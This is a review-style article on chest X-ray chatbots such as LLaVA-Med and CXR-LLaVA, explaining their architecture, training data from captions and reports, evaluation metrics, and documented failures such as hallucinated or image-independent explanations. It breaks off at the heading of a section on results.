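# Vision-language chatbots that explain chest X-rays: LLaVA-Med, CXR-LLaVA and the clinical reliability of their explanations

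## How a chest X-ray chatbot works and what a reliable explanation requires

A chest X-ray chatbot takes a chest X-ray and a written question and answers in ordinary sentences. It runs on a vision-language model, which joins a network that processes images to a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft trained an early medical chatbot of this type, *LLaVA-Med*, on figures from medical papers. Lee, Youn and colleagues (2025) built *CXR-LLaVA* for chest X-rays alone. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 ten open-source vision-language models for chest X-rays were available, along with more than 35 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration.

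The chest X-ray is the most common medical imaging study in the world, and many places have few people trained to read it. Conventional detection programs partly fill this gap by giving a probability for each disease. A chatbot also gives an explanation, which can contain kinds of errors that a probability cannot.

### What a chest X-ray shows and how radiologists report it

X-rays pass easily through air and less easily through fluid, soft tissue and bone, so healthy lungs look dark and the heart and ribs look pale. Much of reading the image is noticing air where there should be none, or something pale where there should be air. Five findings recur in research on these chatbots. The signs in the table follow *Imaging in patients with acute dyspnea* (Milos, Bartha and colleagues, 2023), a review of imaging for sudden breathlessness, and the World Health Organization's definition of consolidation,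 reproduced in *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*.

| Finding | What it is | Typical sign on the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Air between the lung and the chest wall | A thin line at the edge of the lung, with no blood vessels beyond it |
| Pleural effusion | Fluid in that same space | A pale area at the base of the chest with a curved upper edge |
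| Consolidation | Lung tissue that holds pus, cells or fluid in place of air | A dense or fluffy pale patch, sometimes with dark airways running through it |
| Edema | Excess fluid in the lung tissue itself, often from heart failure | Prominent vessels in the upper lungs, fine lines, and in worse cases a pale "batwing" around the center |
| Cardiomegaly | An enlarged heart | A heart shadow that is wide in proportion to the chest |

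None of these signs is always reliable. When a patient lies on their back, the thin line of a pneumothorax may not appear. Radiologists judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, but the direction of the beam affects it. In *Prognostic value of the chest X-ray in patients hospitalised for heart failure*, the median ratio was 0.57 on films shot from back to front and 0.60 on films shot from front to back. Some abnormalities also don't show on an X-ray, however skilled the reader. Milos and colleagues cite a multicenter study of emergency patients in which X-rays revealed only 43.5% of the lung opacities visible on CT.

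A radiologist's report separates observations from conclusions. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, the "findings" describe the image in anatomical and radiological terms, while the "impression" gives a specific diagnosis where possible, a list of alternatives where appropriate, and any further tests. For example, the findings might describe a dense patch in the right lower lobe, which the impression attributes to pneumonia. Reaching that diagnosis takes information from outside the image, such as a fever or a cough. A chatbot that explains a diagnosis also describes the image and draws a conclusion from it, so it can report a patch that isn't there or misinterpret a real one.

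### The reports that models learn from

Most of the material in this field comes from three public collections. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations at a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016, with a report for each examination (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*). The radiologists who wrote those reports had a summary of the patient's condition and could compare the new image with earlier ones, but a chatbot that receives a single image has no summary or earlier images to use. CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, contains 224,316 images of 65,240 patients. The Indiana University collection is much smaller, with 7,470 images and 3,955 reports (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*). Researchers often use it to test a model on patients from hospitals that were not in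 its training data.

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) also introduced the 14 labels that became the field's standard vocabulary: the five findings above, pneumonia, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), lung opacity, lung lesion, enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central chest shadow), fracture, other pleural abnormalities, support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding". Its software searches the impression for phrases that match each label and marks the label positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report does not mention it. For example, "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" produces two negative labels, and "cannot exclude pneumothorax" produces an uncertain one. Some labels are far more common than others. Pleural effusion is positive in 40% of the training examinations, edema in 26%, cardiomegaly in 12%, pneumothorax in 9%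 and consolidation in 7%.

Many tests of chest X-ray chatbots use these labels as the correct answers, but the labels are uncertain. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two board-certified radiologists each checked 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. The sample was small and drew equally on six categories, so this result is not an error rate for the whole collections. Still, agreement was low enough that a difference of a few points between two models may mean little. Even a perfectly extracted label records one radiologist's opinion, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge about the reports they use as their reference.

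### From an image to a sentence

Most current chest X-ray chatbots pair an image network with a language model. Many, including LLaVA-Med and CXR-LLaVA, follow the LLaVA design, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced. Suppose a doctor gives CXR-LLaVA one frontal X-ray and asks whether there is a pneumothorax.

The image first goes to the vision encoder, the network that turns it into numbers. CXR-LLaVA divides a grayscale image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 squares, each 16 pixels wide. For each square, the encoder produces a vector, an ordered list of numbers that also happens to be 1,024 long. Over 24 layers of processing, each square's vector comes to reflect the rest of the image too, so the encoder can represent a faint line near the ribs differently depending on what lies on either side of it.

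A language model cannot use these vectors as they stand, because it works with vectors of another size that represent pieces of text. The projector converts them. In LLaVA it is a single matrix of learned numbers, *W*, and the whole operation is one multiplication:

*H* = *W* · *Z*

Here *Z* stands for the encoder's vectors and *H* for the converted ones, which Liu and colleagues call visual tokens. In CXR-LLaVA the matrix converts each square's 1,024 numbers into 4,096, so it has about four million entries, compared with seven billion parameters in the language model.

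Software meanwhile splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a vector of 4,096 numbers as well. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question tokens as one sequence. From this it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and calculates again. After "There is no", for instance, "pneumothorax" might get a probability of 0.6 and "evidence" 0.3 (invented figures). Liu and colleagues write the probability of a complete answer as a product over its tokens:

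*p*(answer | image, question) = ∏ *p*(*xᵢ* | image, question, *x₁* … *xᵢ₋₁*)

Each token *xᵢ* depends on the image, the question and all the tokens already written. If the answer opens with "Yes", every later word depends on that "Yes", so the explanation that follows is likely to give reasons for "Yes", whatever the X-ray shows.

The formula also shows how a model can produce fluent text without visual evidence. Every factor includes the image, but the probabilities could be the same for every X-ray and the sentences would read just as well. Training does not reliably prevent this, because it rewards the model for predicting the words of real reports, and many of those words can be predicted from the words before them. Pneumothorax is positive in only 9% of CheXpert examinations, so a model that always reports no pneumothorax will usually be right.

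Vision-language models can answer questions about an image without using it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked several models 2,548 yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-Med-7B replied "Yes" to every question it answered and scored 47.9%, while MedGemma-27B-text, a medical language model that received only the text of the questions, scored 55.3%. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images that they had never attached. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to describe and diagnose a nonexistent chest X-ray, Gemini-3-Pro named diseases more often than it called the image normal or declined to give a diagnosis.

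Such models do sometimes use the image. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B often changed their answers when the researchers substituted an X-ray with the opposite label, and Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about the presence of a finding when it had no image. But readers have difficulty telling whether a model has used the image, because the text looks similar either way.

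### Four requirements for a reliable explanation

A doctor can rely on an explanation if its findings are correct, it leaves out nothing that matters, its content depends on the image, and the doctor makes better decisions with it than without it. A chatbot can meet some of these requirements and fail others.

A chatbot's explanation can be correct but incomplete. Lee and colleagues show an X-ray for which CXR-LLaVA correctly described fluid around the left lung but did not mention a pneumothorax on the same side or the tube draining the chest. Omitting the pneumothorax was dangerous because the American College of Radiology lists it among the findings that may need immediate intervention and faster communication than a routine report. An evaluation that counted only fabricated findings would miss this error.

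A chatbot can also give a correct answer without using the image. One that answers "Yes" whenever someone asks about pleural effusion is right about every patient who has one. Answers that do depend on the image can still be wrong. When the X-ray was replaced, Mistral-Small-4-119B, another model in the June 2026 audit, changed 15.0% of its correct answers if the new X-ray had the opposite label and 13.6% if it had the same label. The image had some effect, but the model should have changed all of those answers in the first case and none in the second.

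An explanation's effect on the reader needs its own evidence. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, which NVIDIA's developers published in October 2025 with their model NV-Reason-CXR-3B, reports that expert radiologists who saw the model's full reasoning traces (its step-by-step text) felt more confident, finished reports sooner and had help checking for errors. Speed and confidence are useful when the decisions are right, but a persuasive mistake could also produce both.

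The hardest failure to notice is a correct answer with a false reason. For example, a chatbot might correctly report a pneumothorax in a patient who has one on the left, but cite a visible lung edge on the right as its reason. A test that scores only the answer would give this full marks. But the right lung is healthy and has no such edge, so a doctor who trusted the explanation could treat the wrong side of the chest.

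Researchers have found real cases of this kind in other areas of medicine. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model InternVL correctly assigned a mammogram to a category that calls for more imaging, but its explanation described the examination as normal. Most answers in that study agreed with their explanations. However, on the same grading task, the most common result for every model was that both were wrong, from 56% of cases for MedGemma to 92% for Qwen, so agreement between an answer and its explanation is weak evidence that they are correct. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that models given the same question with different images repeated the same answer and supported it with contradictory visual descriptions, a pattern that fits the word-by-word mechanism.

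### Counting right and wrong answers

Most published results evaluate the answers, using a few measures that can give very different impressions of the same model. For example, in an invented set of 1,000 X-rays, 30 show a pneumothorax. A model finds 2 of the 30 and raises 29 false alarms.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports it | 2 | 29 | 31 |
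| Model does not report it | 28 | 941 | 969 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all images that the model gets right: (2 + 941) / 1,000, or 94.3%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it finds, 2 / 30, or 6.7%. Specificity is the share of images without the finding that it correctly leaves alone, 941 / 970, or 97.0%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are genuine, 2 / 31, or 6.5%. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1 that is high only when both are high:

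F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) ≈ 0.07

A program that never reported a pneumothorax would be 97.0% accurate, which is higher than this model's accuracy, but it would miss every case. For this reason some researchers prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Any program that always returns the same answer scores 50% on this measure, and the model in the example scores 51.8%.

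The invented figures are close to real ones. On the Indiana collection, CXR-LLaVA detected pneumothorax with an accuracy of 0.95, a sensitivity of 0.07 and an F1 score of 0.05. GPT-4-vision, an older general model that Lee and colleagues ran for comparison, had an accuracy of 0.99 and a sensitivity of zero. CXR-LLaVA's average F1 score across six findings was 0.56, which does not show how well it detected pneumothorax, the most urgent of them.

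Precision and F1 also change with the mix of patients. If 300 of the 1,000 images showed a pneumothorax, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would find 20 cases and raise 21 false alarms. Its precision would rise from 6.5% to 49% with no improvement in the model, which is why F1 scores from different collections are hard to compare. When the score comes from CheXpert labels, it reflects only whether the report mentions a finding as present. As Lee and colleagues point out, the labeling software ignores location, so a report that puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side of the chest still counts as correct.

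## Training on figures from medical papers: LLaVA-Med

Li and colleagues built LLaVA-Med in 2023 to show that a medical chatbot could be built on a small budget. They took LLaVA, which could already discuss everyday photographs, and trained it further on figures from published medical papers. Apart from a few sample conversations, nobody wrote questions or labeled images by hand. The training took about 15 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors.

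The figures came from PMC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned images from PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers. Chest X-rays are only one kind of image in it, alongside microscope slides, CT and MRI scans, and photographs of organs.

### Two stages of training

Li and colleagues trained the projector first. They sampled 600,000 figures, paired each with a request to describe it, and trained the model to produce the original caption. They updated only the projector's matrix and left the vision encoder and the language model unchanged. This stage trained the projector to turn medical images into vectors that the language model could connect with medical words.

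The next stage was instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and answers. It used 60,000 figures of five types (chest X-rays, CT, MRI, microscope slides and photographs of organs), each with a conversation about it. This time, training updated the language model as well as the projector.

| | Aligning the projector | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 600,000 figures with captions | 60,000 figures with conversations |
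| Vision encoder | Frozen | Frozen |
| Projector | Trained | Trained |
| Language model | Frozen | Trained |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 |
| Time | About 7 hours | About 8 hours |

The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout LLaVA-Med's training, so it learned nothing about X-rays from that training. In the main version, the encoder was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on images and captions from the web by contrastive pre-training, a method that moves the vectors of matching images and texts together and those of mismatched pairs apart. If CLIP produces nearly the same vectors for a lung with a faint pneumothorax line and a lung without one, the later parts of the model have little information for telling them apart. The images were also only 224 by 224 pixels, a resolution that Li and colleagues acknowledge could be too low to show important details. CXR-LLaVA's images have about five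 times as many pixels.

Aligning the projector made little difference when training started from LLaVA, whose projector already worked. A version that skipped this stage averaged 42.5 on three sets of medical questions, compared with 41.2 for the version that included it. A version trained only in this stage was a worse chatbot than LLaVA, because it had learned to write captions and lost much of its ability to follow other requests. LLaVA-Med's way of answering and explaining therefore comes mainly from the 60,000 conversations.

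### Conversations written without the image

Li and colleagues used a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to write those conversations. For each figure, they gave it the caption and, in the final version of the data, the sentences in the paper that mention the figure. They told GPT-4 that it had no access to the image but asked it to write questions and answers as if it did. They also told it not to use the words "mentioned", "caption" or "context", and to describe its information as being "in the image".

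GPT-4 also had instructions to include only what a viewer could infer from the image without the text, and to leave out diagnostic information. It could only guess what a viewer could infer, because it was not given the image.

The paper's example starts from a chest CT scan in a case report. According to the caption, the scan showed a large lesion with a cavity in the upper lobe of the right lung, which probably extended into the chest wall and was the patient's primary cancer. GPT-4 wrote three questions and answers from this text. The table compares the main statements in the answers with what a CT scan could support.

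| Statement in GPT-4's answers | Likely source | Could the scan support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lesion is toward the back of the right upper lobe | A sentence in the paper | Yes |
| It probably extends into the chest wall | The caption | Yes, as a probability |
| Infections, autoimmune diseases and cancer can all cause such cavities | General medical knowledge | It does not depend on the scan |
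| This lesion suggests cancer | The caption, which gives the diagnosis | Only as one possibility |
| Fast-growing cancer cells may have caused the cavity | The diagnosis plus general knowledge | No |
| A biopsy would have to confirm the diagnosis | General medical knowledge | It does not depend on the scan |

The statement about cancer is the most troubling. GPT-4 had just listed tuberculosis and fungal infection as other causes of the same appearance, and it identified no visual feature that favored cancer. The caption it was given included the diagnosis, yet its answer cites the scan as the reason. The answers also omit the suspected enlarged lymph nodes near the right lung, which the caption mentions.

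Most statements of this kind are probably true of the patients, because the people who wrote the captions knew the cases. But during training, LLaVA-Med is given the image and the question without the caption, and is rewarded for reproducing GPT-4's words. Where the image does not show whether a lesion is cancer, the model can still improve its predictions by learning how often such lesions in journal articles turn out to be cancer. It then learns to present that guess as a finding from the image. Journals also don't publish a random sample of patients. In the model card for a later version, Microsoft warns that the figures may over-represent positive findings and extreme cases.

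One of the sample conversations that Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 handles outside information better than the lung-lesion conversation, which does not separate such information from what is visible in the image. It concerns a chest X-ray of a patient who went on a ventilator on the fourteenth day in hospital. The user supplies the hospital history and the assistant thanks the user for it, which makes clear that the history did not come from the X-ray.

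Li and colleagues found many hallucinated examples in their early data and removed them with a growing list of keywords. They acknowledge that some poor examples probably remain, and suggest that experts could revise the conversations if there were money for it. A keyword filter can remove sentences with telltale wording, but it cannot check whether a lesion is on the left or the right. Li and colleagues did not train a version on conversations written by people who had seen the images, so nobody knows how much of LLaVA-Med's later problems comes from the captions and how much from the encoder or the low resolution.

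Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues (2025) adopted the method in *RadVLM*. They gave a text-only GPT-4o-mini radiologists' reports, abnormality labels and, for some images, the marked locations of findings. From these it generated roughly 83,000 conversations about chest X-rays, written as if the assistant could see the images. These sources describe the image more closely than a journal caption does, although reports can also draw on the patient's history.

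### A chat test whose judge saw no image

Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med's conversational ability with 193 questions about 50 new figures from PMC-15M. GPT-4 generated 143 of the questions using the same procedure as for the training conversations, and the other 50 asked for a detailed description.

LLaVA-Med answered each question from the image. Text-only GPT-4 answered the same question from the caption and the related sentences, and its answer served as the reference. GPT-4 then acted as judge. It read the question, the caption, the sentences and both answers, and gave each answer a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The published result is a relative score:

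relative score = 100 × (score of the model's answer / score of the reference answer)

If the judge gave LLaVA-Med's answer a 4 and the reference an 8, for example, the relative score would be 50.

| Model | All 193 questions | 37 questions on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 36.1 | 41.6 |
| LLaVA-Med after aligning the projector only | 23.3 | 25.8 |
| LLaVA-Med, conversations from captions only | 49.4 | 57.3 |
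| LLaVA-Med, conversations from captions and sentences in the papers | 50.2 | 56.2 |

The best version scored 50.2 overall, and on chest X-rays it scored 56.2 against 41.6 for LLaVA. GPT-4 assigned these scores by comparing the model's answers with its own, using the paper's text instead of the image, so a score of 50 does not mean that half the answers were right. GPT-4 could not confirm a correct description of something the caption left out, and it could give credit for a guess that matched the caption's diagnosis even when the image could not support it.

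The comparison also favored LLaVA-Med over LLaVA, because most of the questions came from the same procedure as LLaVA-Med's training data. Li and colleagues discuss a different bias, the tendency of language models to rate their own writing more highly, and argue that it would lower LLaVA-Med's score relative to GPT-4's but not change the models' ranking. They may be right, but the judge still scored the answers without the image. The test is therefore good evidence that instruction tuning made the chatbot's answers more like medical writing, but weak evidence about whether it reads X-rays.

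### Question answering before and after fine-tuning

Li and colleagues also used three established collections of questions with known answers. VQA-RAD contains questions that clinicians wrote about images of the head, chest and abdomen. SLAKE covers radiology more broadly, and PathVQA covers pathology. Each has closed questions, mostly yes-or-no, and open questions that need a word or short phrase.

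They tested the models on these questions before and after fine-tuning, which here means extra training on each collection's own practice questions. The table gives accuracy for closed questions and recall for open ones, both in percent.

| Model | VQA-RAD closed | VQA-RAD open | SLAKE closed | SLAKE open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, untuned | 59.2 | 20.7 | 50.2 | 26.8 |
| LLaVA-Med, untuned | 61.4 | 28.2 | 52.2 | 39.2 |
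| LLaVA, 3 passes of fine-tuning | 65.1 | 50.0 | 63.2 | 78.2 |
| LLaVA-Med, 3 passes | 66.5 | 55.5 | 64.2 | 80.6 |
| LLaVA-Med, 15 passes | 84.2 | 61.5 | 85.3 | 83.1 |

Before fine-tuning, medical training made almost no difference to accuracy on the closed questions in VQA-RAD. LLaVA-Med answered 61.4% of the 272 questions correctly, and LLaVA, which had no medical training, answered 59.2%, a difference of six questions. When Li and colleagues repeated the training of another version three times, its score on the same questions ranged from 48.9% to 54.4%, a wider spread than the gap between the two models.

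The paper's main comparison, made after fine-tuning, looks much more impressive. LLaVA-Med answered 84.2% of closed VQA-RAD questions correctly and LLaVA 65.1%. But LLaVA-Med had 15 passes through the training questions and LLaVA had three. With three passes each, the gap shrinks to 1.5 points. Medical training did help a great deal on PathVQA, where LLaVA-Med answered 89.2% of closed questions correctly after three passes and LLaVA 63.2%. But PathVQA covers pathology, so these results are little guide to performance on chest X-rays.

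A medical vision encoder helped somewhat. Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on figures from medical papers, and kept the same language model. Before fine-tuning, recall on open VQA-RAD questions rose from 31.7% to 37.8%, while accuracy on closed questions rose only from 59.9% to 60.7%.

Even the high scores are weak evidence that a model can explain its answers well, because an answer such as "yes" or "left lung" contains no reasoning to check. Li and colleagues note that the answers to the test questions almost always appear in the training data, so a model can improve its score by learning which answers are common. A model can also answer some questions of this kind without the image.

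The recall figures have a further weakness. Li and colleagues scored an open answer by the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in it:

recall = reference tokens found in the answer / all reference tokens

Suppose the reference is "right pleural effusion", and count each word as one token. The answer "right pleural effusion and left pneumothorax" contains all three words, so its recall is 100%, even if the model invented the pneumothorax. "No right pleural effusion" also scores 100%, although it means the opposite. Precision, here the share of the answer's words that match the reference, would fall to 50% for the answer with the invented pneumothorax. Recall never falls when a model adds false statements, so long answers have an advantage. Using recall also makes comparisons with other models difficult. According to *PeFoMed*, a later paper on adapting such models to medical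 images, earlier systems had to match the reference answer exactly, while LLaVA-Med only had to include the reference's words.

### An answer about implanted devices

Li and colleagues show a conversation about a chest X-ray from an article on lung injury caused by vaping. When asked what the image showed, LLaVA-Med described patchy pale areas in both lungs and listed infection, inflammation and other lung diseases as possible causes. LLaVA gave a clearly worse answer to the same question, describing a ribcage with wires coming out of it and misidentifying the X-ray as a medical illustration.

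The next question was whether the patient had any implanted devices. LLaVA-Med replied that there appeared to be several, which "may include endotracheal tubes, central venous catheters, and/or pulmonary artery catheters". An endotracheal tube carries air into the windpipe, and the catheters are thin tubes in large blood vessels. The answer is vague, although Li and colleagues present it as precise. The list would suit almost any patient in intensive care. It would be correct if only one of the three devices were present, and it gives no location for any of them. A doctor checking the X-ray needs to know which tubes are there and where their tips lie.

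The list is general knowledge about which devices such patients often have, though it reads like an observation because it follows "Yes" in a conversation about a particular image. GPT-4, working from the caption, named only one device, an endotracheal tube that the article's authors had marked with a yellow line. Token recall would not penalize LLaVA-Med for the two extra kinds of catheter.

GPT-4's reference answer is also flawed because it describes pale areas that are "rapidly worsening", which nobody can see on one X-ray. Someone must have compared the X-ray with an earlier image or followed the patient's illness. The chat test used answers like this as the standard for judging LLaVA-Med.

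### Version 1.5 and tests on chest X-rays

Li and colleagues released LLaVA-Med version 1.5 on May 13, 2024, and describe it as significantly better than the original. It uses Mistral-7B, a newer language model. Microsoft restricts it to research and to reproducing the paper's results. The company rules out its use in clinical care or clinical decisions, and says any deployed use, commercial or otherwise, is out of scope.

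Researchers still use LLaVA-Med as a test case. In October 2026, Zou, Zhou and colleagues included it when they tested a program that looks for phrases the image does not support (*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*). But LLaVA-Med is small and old by the standards of December 2026, so its results do not show the limits of newer chatbots.

Several tests suggest that LLaVA-Med makes little use of the chest X-ray. Lee and colleagues left the model out of their comparison with CXR-LLaVA because it wrote nearly identical reports for very different X-rays.

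In a June 2026 audit, Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-Med-7B's answers depended on the X-ray. The model answered "Yes" to every question. The researchers replaced the X-ray with another patient's, random noise or a photograph of a cat, or covered the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. Apart from a few blank replies, none of the model's correct answers changed. On questions about whether a finding was present, its accuracy was 59.7%, roughly the share of questions for which "Yes" was correct. Its balanced accuracy was 50.0%, no better than chance.

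The researchers' standard question required a one-word answer, which may partly explain LLaVA-Med's constant "Yes". When they removed that requirement, only 1.5% of the model's replies contained a usable yes or no.

An older test, *Worse than Random?* (2024), found version 1.5 less uniform but still poor. It pairs a question about something an image shows with one about something it does not show, and gives credit only when the model gets both right. On chest X-rays, version 1.5 scored 31.8% on questions about findings and 9.8% on questions about their position. Random guessing would have scored about 37% on each. When each question counted separately, the model scored 62.7% and 54.2%, so it often got one question in a pair right and the other wrong.

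*MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) compared both versions of LLaVA-Med on 5,587 questions about 790 chest X-rays. The original answered 69.8% correctly and version 1.5 answered 68.4%. Version 1.5 was much better at anatomy, where accuracy rose from 69.8% to 84.0%, but worse at visible signs of disease, where it fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Explaining a diagnosis depends mostly on those signs, so the newer version was less suited to it.

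LLaVA-Med showed more weaknesses in longer answers. In open descriptions, version 1.5 covered about half as much of the reference content as the original version and invented content almost as often. Deperrois and colleagues had LLaVA-Med write reports for X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and hold conversations about them. The table compares it with general models and with models trained on chest X-rays. The GREEN score measures clinical agreement with the radiologist's report, here out of 100.

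| Test | LLaVA-Med | General model | Model trained on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions (Chang and colleagues) | 69.8%; version 1.5: 68.4% | LLaVA-NeXT-7B: 51.8%; GPT-4o: 79.4% | CheXagent: 73.9% |
| Recall in descriptions (Chang and colleagues) | 25.2%; version 1.5: 13.3% | LLaVA-NeXT-7B: 10.9%; GPT-4o: 33.7% | CheXagent: 33.9% |
| GREEN score for reports (Deperrois and colleagues) | 5.0 | LLaVA-OneVision: 11.9 | CheXagent: 28.5 |
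| Conversation, out of 10 (Deperrois and colleagues) | 4.0 | LLaVA-OneVision: 4.7 | RadVLM: 7.0 |

By 2025, LLaVA-Med had lost its 2023 lead over general models in some of these tests. LLaVA-OneVision is about the same size and had no medical training, yet it wrote better reports than LLaVA-Med. Deperrois and colleagues suggest that its newer design and training explain this. Their conversation scores have the same weakness as the 2023 chat test, because GPT-4o judged the answers from text alone, but their report scores also favor LLaVA-OneVision.

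Radiologists assessed version 1.5 in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026). They chose 60 X-rays of various parts of the body, 60 CT images and 60 MRI images that each clearly showed the patient's problem. Given only the X-ray, LLaVA-Med named the correct diagnosis in one of the 60 cases. When the researchers added the patient's age, sex and complaint, it was right in nine. GPT-4o, the general OpenAI model they tested in the same period, was right in 12 cases without these details and 20 with them.

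The researchers also asked which finding in the image had led to each diagnosis, and two radiologists judged whether that finding would fit the diagnosis, even if it wasn't in the image. When given the patient's details, LLaVA-Med named a fitting finding in 118 of the 180 cases across all three types of image, but the correct diagnosis in only 34. In 117 cases, it reported a finding that wasn't there, or misidentified the type of image or the part of the body.

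## Training on chest X-rays and their reports: CXR-LLaVA

CXR-LLaVA differs from LLaVA-Med mainly in that its vision encoder was trained on chest X-rays and its language model on the reports radiologists had written about them. Lee and colleagues, at Seoul National University Hospital and the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, built it mainly to write reports, though it also answers questions. Their study appeared in *European Radiology* in January 2025.

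The study covers version 2.0, which takes the 512-by-512 grayscale images described earlier. Its encoder is a vision transformer, ViT-L/16, and its language model is Meta's LLaMA-2 with seven billion parameters. An October 2023 preprint by Lee and colleagues describes an earlier version with an older type of encoder and a 13-billion-parameter language model. That encoder reduced the whole X-ray to a single vector, while version 2.0 gives the language model a separate vector for each square of the image. The results below are for version 2.0 unless otherwise noted.

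### Four training steps

The training images were 592,580 frontal X-rays from seven public collections. MIMIC-CXR provided 217,699 of them, each with a report. The other 374,881 had labels and came from hospitals in the United States, Spain, Vietnam, Italy and elsewhere. Some of these collections also mark where each abnormality is, but Lee and colleagues did not use that information.

| Step | Images | Text or label | Part that learns |
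|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | 374,881 labeled X-rays | One of two labels | Vision encoder |
| Contrastive pre-training | All 592,580 X-rays | Names of the findings | Vision encoder |
| Aligning the projector | MIMIC-CXR | Reports rewritten by GPT-4 | Projector |
| Instruction tuning | MIMIC-CXR | Rewritten reports and GPT-4 dialogues | Projector and language model (in the 2023 version) |

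In the first step, the encoder learned to separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones. An image with any disease label counted as abnormal, and an image labeled "no finding" counted as normal. This labeling is crude, because a pneumothorax and an enlarged heart get the same label. Given one abnormal and one normal X-ray, the encoder in the 2023 version rated the abnormal one as more suspicious about 92% of the time.

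Contrastive pre-training then trained the encoder to tell the findings apart. Lee and colleagues paired each X-ray with a list of its findings, such as "atelectasis, pleural effusion". The list does not include a side, so an X-ray with fluid on the left and one with fluid on the right have the same text, and this step does not train the encoder to distinguish them. The 2023 version had an extra round of contrastive pre-training on full reports, which do give locations.

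The remaining steps, projector alignment and instruction tuning, were much the same as in LLaVA-Med. In the 2023 version, instruction tuning took about 50 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, and the encoder stayed frozen.

### What GPT-4 removed from the reports

Because the Boston reports contain much that nobody could learn from one X-ray, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each of them before training. The 2023 preprint prints the instructions, which told GPT-4 to:

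- avoid words that imply a comparison, such as "new", "stable" and "improved"
- leave out the side view and the patient's age, sex and medical history
- replace measurements in millimeters or centimeters
- delete every mention of catheters, tubes and other medical devices

GPT-4 also wrote two questions and answers for each X-ray. One question came from an imagined student and was about the location, number or presence of abnormalities. The other asked for possible diagnoses without reference to the patient's history.

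This is better training material than LLaVA-Med's, because the source text is a radiologist's description of the same X-ray. But deleting the patient's history from a report does not remove its influence on the radiologist's conclusion. Suppose a radiologist called a pale patch pneumonia because the patient had a fever. GPT-4 would delete the mention of fever but keep the diagnosis, since it was also instructed to include the report's conclusion. The model would then learn to name pneumonia from an image that shows only a pale patch.

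Lee and colleagues removed mentions of devices from the training reports because the model hallucinated when they were left in. Radiologists use many names for the same device. A feeding tube, for example, may appear as a nasogastric tube, a Levin tube or a Dobhoff tube. Radiologists also often give figures for the position of a device's tip, and language models are unreliable with numbers.

That choice removed one of the main uses of a chest X-ray. Doctors often order one to check that a pacemaker, chest tube or catheter is in the right place, as Johnson and colleagues note in their description of MIMIC-CXR. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports that lines and tubes are the second most common type of abnormal finding on these images. In its data from the Mayo Clinic, 8.4% of the devices were in the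 wrong position.

A CXR-LLaVA report that mentions no tubes is therefore not evidence that the patient has none. It will not mention breathing tubes, feeding tubes or catheters even when the patient has several.

The model gives somewhat more information when asked a direct question. Lee and colleagues had it state whether each of 518 X-rays from Stanford showed any support device. It had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.68. According to the 2023 preprint, 266 of these X-rays showed a device, so the model found about 221 and raised about 81 false alarms. It can often detect that a device is present, but "support devices" covers everything from pacemakers to feeding tubes, and the rewritten reports did not train the model to name a device or locate its tip. If a doctor asks whether a breathing tube is too low, the model may well produce a fluent answer, but the doctor should disregard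 it.

Later developers have trained models to report devices. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues trained their model, MAIRA-X, on 3.1 million examinations from the Mayo Clinic to report nine types of line and tube, with the position of the tip and any change since the last X-ray. The gap in CXR-LLaVA's reports therefore results from how its developers prepared the data, and other chatbots need not share it.

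### Results on three collections

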